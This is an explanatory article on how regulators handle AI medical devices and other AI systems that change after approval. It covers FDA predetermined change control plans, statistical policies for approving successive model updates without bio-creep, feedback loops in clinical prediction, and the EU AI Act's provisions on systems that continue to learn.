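Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that follows an authorised plan no longer needs a new 510(k) or a supplement. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to the older device it was compared with. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

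The law covers all types of device, including those without AI. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) is a draft policy for this wider group. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finalising it among the FDA device centre's priorities for 2026.

The FDA issued draft guidance on these plans for AI devices in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). The final guidance widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general, specified which kinds of application can establish or amend a plan, and added recommendations on what to tell users, as three FDA officials explained in a webinar of the same title (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025).

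The agency issued another version in August 2025 under the same title, but the substance seems to have changed little. The summary page for FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists no changes from December and describes the same three-part plan and application routes. A summary of the new text by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also matches the old one, and both versions have their decision chart on page 18. One reason for the new version may be that the December text took its definition of AI from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

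The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers do not have to use a plan. But once the FDA authorises a plan, it legally becomes part of the device. A manufacturer that departs from it will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded product, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It considers three kinds generally suitable:

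- better performance, through retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population
- new sources of input or compatible equipment, such as another make of scanner
- certain changes in use, such as a claim about a subgroup of the original patients once the manufacturer has enough data on them

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. The manufacturer first explains how it will collect cases that represent the patients the device is for, and how it will replace older data as patients and treatment change. It also explains how it will establish the correct answer for each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard, and how it will keep test cases away from the people developing the model.

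The protocol then specifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift in the inputs. The manufacturer has to separately justify any change to a neural network's architecture, such as adding layers.

The manufacturer chooses its evaluation measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not install the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

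The last part of the protocol covers the update, including how the software will reach hospitals, how the label will change and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. It also asks whether the manufacturer will run stored patient data through the new model, and whether it will tell patients if their results differ in a clinically meaningful way.

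The third part of the plan is the impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes individually and then together. The combined assessment matters because two changes can each pass separately and still interact badly. Suppose one change retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, and another lets it accept a new brand of sensor. An alarm threshold that works well with the old sensor may be wrong for the new one.

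A plan therefore fixes the range of change and the learning procedure, and keeps the original device as a baseline. The manufacturer avoids a review by the FDA but still does all the testing. One stated goal of the protocol is for the manufacturer to produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it on file. If the manufacturer later applies for something else, it summarises the changes it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review them again. An error in the manufacturer's own evaluation could therefore reach patients unless monitoring or an inspection caught it.

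### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

In one of the guidance's several invented examples, software in an intensive care unit analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires a statistically significant reduction in the false-alarm rate. It also requires the sensitivity, the share of real episodes that set off the alarm, to stay within a margin z of the original device's y%.

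The FDA leaves y and z as letters. To see how such a test works, suppose that y is 90 and z is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the new sensitivity is above 87%, after allowing for chance. If the test contains n real episodes and the retrained model detects a share p of them, a simple version of the condition is

p − 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) > 0.87

With 1,000 episodes and p = 90%, the left side is 88.1% and the model passes. With 200 episodes and the same p, the left side is 85.8% and the model fails. A model that detects 89% of 1,000 episodes passes narrowly, with a left side just under 87.1%. The margin thus lets the manufacturer trade a little sensitivity for fewer false alarms. Each update is compared with the original device, so these small losses cannot add up over successive updates.

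In the first of the FDA's two scenarios, the manufacturer collects data and retrains the model as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users, documents the change in its quality system and installs the new model. It does not need to file a new submission.

In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds the same false-alarm rate and the same sensitivity as before. But the model can now also predict instability before it begins, which the earlier version could not do, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan did not mention prediction and contained no method for testing it, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission. (The retrained model also failed to reduce false alarms, which was the purpose of the planned change, but the FDA bases its conclusion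 on the new claim.)

The second scenario is more relevant to AI systems that keep learning. The new ability was an unplanned result of ordinary retraining. The manufacturer noticed it only because someone looked beyond the measures in the plan. The planned tests might also have missed an unexpected change that was harmful.

Paulsen and colleagues give another example, an imaging system that uses a drug to highlight possible cancers. Its plan allowed retraining that made it 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, but using it with a different dose of the drug required a new submission. In both examples, whether a change needs a new submission depends on what the device is for and how well it performs, not on how many weights change.

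### Automatic updates and updates for one hospital

A plan has to state whether each change will be automatic or manual. In an automatic update, which the FDA equates with continuous learning, software implements the change by itself. An update is manual if it involves human input, review or decision-making. If a model retrains itself overnight but an engineer has to release the new version, the update would therefore count as manual.

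The FDA says it will consider plans that include automatic updates, which it describes as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on the updates and recommends discussing such updates with the agency before applying. It does not set a separate standard of evidence for them, so each decision depends on the device's benefits and risks and on the FDA's experience with earlier plans.

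Full automation would be difficult even with the agency's permission. To score a new version of the patient monitor, someone has to decide which patients were really unstable, which often requires clinicians. A developer could give this job to another AI model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating language models used as judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked how to evaluate a supervisory AI agent, but did not specify the evidence needed for an update that an AI judge selects. The paper on AI judges proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, and says this proposal still needs testing.

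A plan must also state whether a change will apply to every device on the market or only to some, such as those at one hospital. For local changes, the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them, and the labelling should cover site-specific versions. Local updates could be valuable because hospitals differ in their patients and equipment. But the copies at different hospitals would gradually become different devices, as would aircraft that each learn in flight.

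Under the sensitivity calculation, a hospital that records 200 episodes could not confirm that its own version was good enough, even if that version worked exactly as well as the original. The manufacturer could wait for more cases, accept a wider margin, or combine results from many hospitals. Combining results would mainly test the updating method, though, and one hospital's version could still be worse than the average.

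### How many devices have plans

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, but few appear to have change plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, used FDA databases to identify 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The FDA granted the first in the third quarter of 2023.

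*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. The two figures are hard to reconcile because, if both counts were complete, 2024 alone would account for about two thirds of all the plans from the three years. The studies may have selected devices or identified plans differently, but in both, a large majority of devices had no plan.

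Less information is available about the kinds of change that plans allow. The second study groups its 28 plans by medical specialty, with 15 in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a news report on the first study, gives no breakdown by type of change, and the FDA does not appear to publish one. Of the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. Since the FDA expects all three parts before it authorises a plan, most of the missing parts may be absent only from the public summaries.

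Fibresolve is a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. It is locked, meaning that it does not learn between releases. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to it under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to check that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

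It is unclear from public sources whether any authorised device changes its own model without a person releasing the update. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as locked. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* described most of them as using fixed algorithms, which leaves room for exceptions. The available counts are a poor guide because they record whether a device has a change plan, and a plan may cover only manual updates.

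### Can a plan cover changes nobody foresaw?

The main criticism is that a plan can include only changes the manufacturer anticipates when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices, and that a plan's flexibility in practice depends on what the regulator accepts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan does not give general permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. BioWorld reports that the industry association AdvaMed called the guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for such plans.

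Supporters compare the plans with the older system of separate submissions. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks would delay improvements that benefit patients. The FDA's legal task also limits what the plans can cover. Before authorising a plan, the FDA must find that the device will remain safe and effective after each listed change, which it cannot do for a change that nobody has described. A manufacturer that thinks of a new change later can apply to amend the plan, and the FDA says it will concentrate its review on the parts that differ most.

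A plan is more flexible than a list of changes suggests, although the critics are right about open-ended learning. The manufacturer of the patient monitor has to know what the device is for and which measurements would show that it still works, but does not have to foresee which patients the device will learn from or what its weights will become. The purpose and the measurements are fairly clear for an alarm that detects one condition, but much less clear for a chatbot that discusses any symptom a patient mentions, because retraining could make its advice worse on topics that no test covers. The FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, so nobody has yet tested a plan on one in practice.

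Low uptake is also a problem for the supporters' case. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests the process is accessible, and they conclude that some barriers remain unidentified. One possible explanation is that preparing a plan takes work at the start, while its benefit depends on how often the manufacturer expects to retrain the model. For a model that changes only every few years, an ordinary submission may be easier.

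### The UK, Canada and Japan

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five joint principles for these plans in 2023. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the principles require planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. Health Canada then included the plans in its 2025 guidance on applications for machine-learning devices, and the UK government has said it intends to provide for them in its device regulations. Japan had already changed its law on medicines and devices in 2019, with effect from 2020. Under its IDATEN system, the regulator approves a plan for future changes, and the company then notifies the regulator before making each one. An American manufacturer, by contrast, can keep the evidence for a change on file until its next application. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that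 the provider defined in advance.

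## Approving a long series of updates without slow decline

A change plan like the FDA's needs a rule for deciding when a retrained model may replace the current one. The agency's 2019 discussion paper did not specify one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared several rules a manufacturer might choose and found that one of the most natural lets a device get steadily worse.

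Suppose a model detects 90% of cases, and an update passes if its sensitivity is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. If ten updates in a row each lose a full point, sensitivity falls to 80% even though each one correctly passed its test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It arises in trials where a new drug only has to be about as good as an existing one, and each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next.

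Tests can also pass harmful updates by chance. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n independent harmful updates passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 64% when n = 20. This matters more for software than for drugs because developers can propose new versions quickly and cheaply. Larger test sets do not prevent bio-creep, which occurs even when every test result is correct, and choosing a better comparison does not prevent approvals by chance.

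### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues call a new model acceptable relative to an old one if no performance measure is worse by more than a margin ε and at least one is better. They used sensitivity and specificity, with ε = 5 percentage points for both. Two acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose model B is 2.5 points lower than model A in sensitivity and 1.25 points higher in specificity, and model C is 2.5 points lower than B in specificity and 1.25 points higher in sensitivity. Each step is acceptable, but C is 1.25 points worse than A on both measures.

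The study compared six policies:

- Fixed keeps the original model, and Blind approves every update.
- Reset compares each candidate with the most recently approved model, and Baseline compares it with the original. Both use tests with a 5% error rate.
- BAC, short for "bad approval count", compares each candidate with every model approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but tolerates more errors while the device is demonstrably improving.

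An approval is bad here if the model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. A correctly approved model therefore can't be more than 5 points below the device's best previous sensitivity or specificity.

To limit errors due to chance, BAC gives candidate t a test with error rate αₜ and requires that

α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ 0.2

where the sum covers a moving window of 15 time steps. The expected number of bad approvals in the window cannot exceed this sum. If the developer proposes one model per step and divides the budget equally, each candidate faces a test with an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%. Once a candidate leaves the window, its share becomes available again.

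BAC can compare a candidate with many earlier models without using more of the budget, because it runs the comparisons from the oldest model to the newest and stops at the first failure. A bad approval then requires an error on the first comparison that the candidate should have failed, which has a probability of at most αₜ.

BABR raises the limit from 0.2 to 0.2 × (1 + b), where b is the number of new benchmarks in the window. A benchmark is an approved model that has beaten the previous benchmark with no margin allowed. If the policy counted approvals instead, a developer could raise the limit by alternating between two models that are each acceptable as a replacement for the other.

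### What the error budget costs

The study used simulated developers and no patient data, and ran each scenario 50 times. The table gives sensitivity in percent, either for the final model or averaged over the whole period.

| Policy | Slow deterioration, final | Rise and fall, final | Growing training data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
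| Blind | no better than chance | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

In the slow-deterioration case, the developer kept proposing the kind of trade that led from A to C above. Reset approved about nine of these updates and lost about seven points each of sensitivity and specificity. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost about one point.

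The Baseline policy, which compares each update with the original model, did badly when models first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. The original had a sensitivity of about 70%, so the policy could approve an update that lowered sensitivity from 80% to 70%. It approved about 42 updates, with up to 6.3 bad approvals per window. A fixed original baseline protects the device's starting performance but not later gains.

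The error budget mostly cost time. When the developer retrained on growing data, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95%, but BAC's average was almost ten points below Blind's. The first model in this scenario had only 20 training cases, so waiting probably cost more than it would for a mature device. Compared with Reset, BAC gave up 1.5 points of average sensitivity here and 1.8 points in the scenario with large improvements. (In that last scenario, the text reports a 4% gap between the final models under Reset and BABR, but the results table shows almost none.)

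Researchers choose what a simulated developer proposes, so these results don't show how often real updates are harmful. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) gives some indication. In 12 tasks built from existing clinical data, 20% of the updates that scored better in validation were no better on new data. Across five collections of mostly non-clinical data, this was true of 38% to 64% of updates with a validation gain of half a point or less, and at most 4% of those with a gain above two points. A stricter test removed nearly all the false improvements, but it is applied to each update separately and has no budget for a series.

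BAC's guarantee also assumes that the population stays much the same. In a final scenario, every candidate was worse than the current model on average, but the performance of both varied over time and the candidate sometimes looked better. BAC approved about 0.8 bad updates per run, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% with no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies how to control errors when the population shifts.

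Even in a stable population, the limit on bad approvals applies only to 15 steps at a time. If the window were unlimited, the budget for bad approvals would eventually run out and approvals would almost stop. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could examine the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Reusing test data, and updating without end

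These policies test each candidate on newly collected cases, which are expensive in medicine. Reusing a test set avoids this expense, but a developer who sees detailed scores will gradually fit the models to its peculiarities. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) therefore tell the developer only whether each update passed.

Even this leaks some information, because each answer can influence the next proposal. For T updates there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests, depending on the earlier answers. Ten updates give 1,023 possible tests, so dividing a 5% error rate equally leaves about 0.005% for each. The researchers recover much of this loss by recycling. When an update passes, its share of the error rate moves to later tests, since approving a good update is not an error. A confident developer can assign the full 5% to the first update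 and pass it on after each success, but the first failure then leaves nothing for later tests. In the researchers' experiments, recycling controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

A budget can also cover an unlimited number of updates if the shares shrink quickly enough. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave update r a share proportional to 1/r². The total stays finite because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. They applied this to AI systems that analyse data, for example to decide whether two drug products are equivalent. The limit on false positives was 5%, and the chance of ever deploying a version that broke a slightly stricter limit was at most 0.5%. Validation kept the false-positive rate at or below 4.5%, whereas without it the rate reached 9.8% in one task and 18.3% in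 the other. The validated systems kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power available from the best valid updates.

Later updates need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. If an update's true error rate is one point below the limit, the formula from Sun and colleagues shows that about 23,000 test datasets are enough for the first update and 57,000 for the hundredth. Sun and colleagues can simulate these datasets, but the manufacturer of a diagnostic device needs real patients with confirmed diagnoses.

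### Adjusting a locked model's predictions

Approval policies treat each update as an entirely new model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, studied a form of bounded adaptation in which the original model stays locked and only a correction to its output changes. The simplest version is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ₀ − θ₁·s))

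where s is the locked model's score and p is the probability shown to the doctor. If s is the log-odds of the original prediction, then θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1 leave it unchanged, and lowering θ₀ to −0.5 turns a prediction of 20% into 13%. Other versions add a few patient variables, such as age, or the score of a second model that the developer keeps retraining.

The method starts with a probability distribution centred on the initial coefficients and updates it by Bayes' theorem as outcomes arrive. A narrow starting distribution keeps the correction close to its initial value for longer. A variant called MarBLR also allows for the possibility that the right correction may change at any step, so it can adapt faster when patients or treatment change.

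The safety guarantee compares the corrected model with the original. Each prediction has a loss, −log(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Over T patients, the average harm from updating is

R = (1/T) · Σ (loss of corrected model − loss of original model)

For the basic method, the upper bound on R shrinks roughly as (d/T) · log(1 + T/d), where d is the number of coefficients. Ignoring constants, the bound after 1,000 patients is about 0.012 with two coefficients and about 0.12 with 36. In the hospital study below, the locked model's average loss was 0.099, so a bound of 0.12 would allow the loss to more than double. The guarantee is therefore useful only when few coefficients can change. MarBLR's bound has an additional term that doesn't shrink over time.

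The bound holds even if the population changes, the original model is poor, or an adversary chooses the data. It does require that the correction can return to the original model. The bound applies only to average performance, so the corrected model can still be worse for a while, or for a particular group of patients. In one simulation, the second model suddenly deteriorated after 100 patients. The combined predictions got worse too, then recovered as the method reduced that model's weight.

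The hospital study used 108,002 past admissions to UCSF Health in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which were made in 2,756 of the admissions. The researchers trained the original model on the first 2,500 admissions and then ran through the rest in order. They used AUC, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the model ranked patients by risk, and a calibration index, where 0 is perfect, to measure how far its probabilities were from observed rates.

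| Model | AUC | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Locked, with basic correction | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Locked, with MarBLR correction | 0.907 | 0.450 |
| Locked and retrained models combined, basic method | 0.924 | 0.429 |
| Retrained model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 |

COPD diagnoses became less common over the period, and the correction gradually lowered the predictions to match. This barely changed the AUC, because rescaling a score leaves the order of patients almost the same. Retraining improved the ranking, while the Bayesian method improved calibration and provided the guarantee. A manufacturer would probably start with more than 2,500 cases, so the locked model may be a weak comparison.

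Freezing the original model offers less protection when a hospital can respond to only a limited number of alerts. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined updates that add laboratory results for the patients who have them. In one experiment, alerts went to the top 20% of patients. Compared with plain retraining, the update cut the share of admissions caught among patients without lab results by 72% to 80% in all five racial groups. Freezing the original model and adding a term for the lab results kept these patients in the same order relative to each other, but patients with results moved ahead of them, and alerts caught only 7.3% of admissions among those without results. Changing how the hospital compiled the alert list closed the gap. Sensitivity over all patients could easily hide such a loss, so an approval test would need separate measures for these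 groups and enough cases in each.

### When a correct warning looks false

All these methods learn from recorded outcomes, but a medical model can change those outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to the warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up and the warning looks false.

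Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 60 of the 80, so its sensitivity is 75%. Treatment prevents 40 of those 60 cases. The records then contain 40 cases, of which the model flagged 20, so its sensitivity appears to be 50%. Now suppose that the developer retrains on these records and the new model flags exactly the 40 recorded cases. Its sensitivity appears to be 100%, but it flags only half of the 80 patients who would develop low blood pressure without treatment. More data would reduce the statistical uncertainty in this estimate but would not correct it. Reset, Baseline and BAC would all tend to approve the new model, and patients like the 40 whom treatment protected would no longer trigger a warning.

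The Bayesian guarantee doesn't help either. It would still hold for the recorded outcomes, but these reflect what happens to patients under current treatment, while a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know what would happen without treatment. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs accurate outcomes and that the COPD model could influence those outcomes in use. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) studied repeated updates in which each model learns from patients whose treatment the previous model had influenced, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*.

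A harmful model can also appear accurate. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, those patients do badly and the prediction looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* characterises the models that harm patients while remaining accurate, and notes that a decline in a model's ability to rank patients can be a sign that using it helps.

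### Proposed corrections

The most direct remedy is to withhold predictions for a random group of patients and evaluate the model on them. But Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this could put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the warnings. They also warn against simply adding treatment as an input to the model. Sicker patients are more likely to be treated, so the model may learn that treatment indicates danger, which makes the mismatch worse.

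In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) designed a monitor that accumulates evidence of declining performance while accounting for treatment. They demonstrated it on a risk calculator for nausea after surgery. In their simulations, too much trust in the model could delay detection, because if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain in whom to detect an error.

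Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the model's warnings prevented and add them back. For the share of flagged patients who would really have become ill, their formula is

corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall case rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the sepsis example, the model flagged 10% of patients, 20% of those flagged became ill, and the model lowered the overall rate by 4 percentage points. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.04/0.10 = 60%, which matches the true share. In the simulations, when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share was about 65% too low in relative terms and the uncorrected sensitivity about 40% too low. The corrected figures were close to the true ones.

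The 4-point figure is hard to determine. The researchers calculate it from the treatment's effect and the change in how many patients receive the treatment. This requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and nobody can test whether any of it is missing. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and no hospital has trialled it.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing patients just above and just below the treatment threshold, who should be otherwise similar. Updates complicate the comparison because earlier patients' outcomes change the model and therefore who gets treated next. The proposed analysis matches patients on the risks that both the old and new versions of the model would predict for them. According to the paper, a model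 updated too early or too often can also end up fitting random noise.

### Use on real devices

There appears to be no public account of an authorised device that uses Feng's approval policies. China's regulator does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The regulator compares a retrained model with the last registered version and requires a new submission if performance differs by a statistically significant amount. Comparing with the registered version keeps small losses from accumulating unnoticed between registrations. However, a small test set is less likely to show a significant difference, so manufacturers have little reason to collect a large one.

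*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the same name that retrains a model, compares it with a fixed reference and then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. Afdideh and colleagues tested the prototype on public sepsis and brain-tumour data, with thresholds chosen for illustration. In the sepsis test, the reference sensitivity was 72.3% and the tolerance was 1.5 points, so AEGIS correctly sent a version with 70.2% sensitivity for review. It then approved the next version, which had 69.7%, and this is hard to reconcile with that tolerance. After the researchers corrupted the training data, sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected the update and raised the alarm.

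The fixed reference protects against bio-creep the same way Feng's Baseline policy does. But AEGIS scores every sepsis model on the same 4,067 patients, so a long series of updates would also need a correction for reusing the test set.

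## The EU AI Act's rules for systems that continue to learn

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider (the company that sells a system under its own name) does not have to repeat the assessment when it makes changes that it described at the first assessment. This exemption is much like the FDA's change plans, but it also covers systems outside medicine, such as those that rank job applicants. For a hiring tool, no authority approves the description beforehand, because the provider carries out the assessment itself.

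### The provisions on learning

Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", in the current wording given by Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The word "may" means that a frozen model also counts as an AI system. The duties on a learning system depend on whether it is high-risk, since the definition imposes none. High-risk systems include CV-sorting software, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

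Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" after release requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the modified system legally becomes a new one.

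Without an exception, a system that keeps learning could count as a new system every time it learned something. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes to a learning system and its performance if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Recital 128, which is part of the Act's preamble, adds the condition that the provider must also have assessed the changes. A preamble can guide how a court reads the law but doesn't create duties by itself.

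Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased output influences its later input. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any remaining loops with appropriate measures, which the Act does not list.

### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the provisions on continued learning.

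Systems already on sale have an exemption that could last much longer. If a vendor launches a hiring tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A tool intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the definition of a substantial modification depends on whether the change was planned for in the first conformity assessment, and this tool never had an assessment. It is therefore unclear whether monthly retraining would end the exemption.

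### A hiring tool that retrains every month

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. He considers several changes to it, including periodic retraining on the latest twelve months of applications. Suppose that the vendor retrains the model every month and uses recruiters' decisions about whom to interview as the correct answers. The exemption might then apply to Schnurr's examples as follows:

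| Change | Could the provider fix it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on applications for the same jobs | Yes, because the data source, method, tests and limits can stay the same |
| New scoring weights or a lower shortlist cut-off | Yes, if the description gives a permitted range |
| Use for all the retailer's jobs | Perhaps, if the first assessment covers those jobs |
| A newer version of the underlying language model | Difficult, because nobody yet knows how it will behave |
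| Video analysis, or use for internal promotions | Only if the first assessment covers these functions and uses |

Schnurr thinks that adding video analysis and internal promotions would probably be a substantial modification if these changes were not foreseen in the first assessment. He leaves most other cases open. Even routine retraining can shift performance between demographic groups, which may affect compliance.

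It is also unclear whether a tool like this "continues to learn" in the legal sense. The preamble describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but here the vendor's engineers might retrain the model and release each version by hand. *Update Opacity* (2026) counts periodic retraining as a change that a provider can determine in advance. The classification may matter little for the exemption, since the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes. It matters more for feedback loops, because the Article 15(4) rule on them covers only systems that continue to learn. A vendor that retrained by hand would still have to examine its data for bias under Article 10, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

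### What the vendor would have to document

The Act contains no model description, but one for this tool could specify that:

- the vendor retrains on the first day of each month, using the previous twelve months of applications for entry-level retail jobs
- the model's inputs, architecture and training method do not change
- each new version must reach a stated accuracy and keep the shortlisting rate for each demographic group within a stated distance of the originally assessed version
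- if a version fails, the previous one stays in use

Like an FDA plan, this fixes the learning procedure and the range of acceptable results. Article 43(4) does not clearly require the vendor to predict the weights as well. A much weaker statement, such as "we will retrain the model periodically to maintain performance", would hardly amount to the detailed description that Annex IV requires, although the annex does not define "detailed".

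The vendor must also document changes after making them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the annex into questions for providers of hiring systems, including how they distinguish relevant changes from minor ones and whether their records give the date, the person responsible and the justification for each change. If the vendor retrains the system monthly, an inspector could use these records to check whether a year's twelve small changes added up to a large one.

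Testing a new version on a small share of real applications before releasing it fully would be sensible. But Schnurr points out that a trial inside a service already on the market could count either as development or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's general exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The vendor could reduce the legal risk by including the trial in its advance description.

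If the retailer itself makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment. The vendor must give the retailer technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless the vendor had ruled out such a change, which the Act allows it to do.

### How biased output becomes training data

Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified applicants come from groups A and B, and the tool initially shortlists 100 from each. Recruiters see only the shortlist. They invite 50 applicants from A and 45 from B, a difference small enough to miss in one month. The vendor records everyone else as rejected and retrains the model on these records.

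For simplicity, assume that each new shortlist of 200 has the same proportions as the previous month's invitations. Group B's share of the next shortlist is then 45/95, or 47.4%. If recruiters keep the same slight preference, every retraining multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.9. After n retrainings, group B's share is

0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

which is 34.7% after six months and 22.0% after a year. If the vendor had frozen the model, group B would still make up half of every shortlist. Using twelve months of data instead of one would slow the decline.

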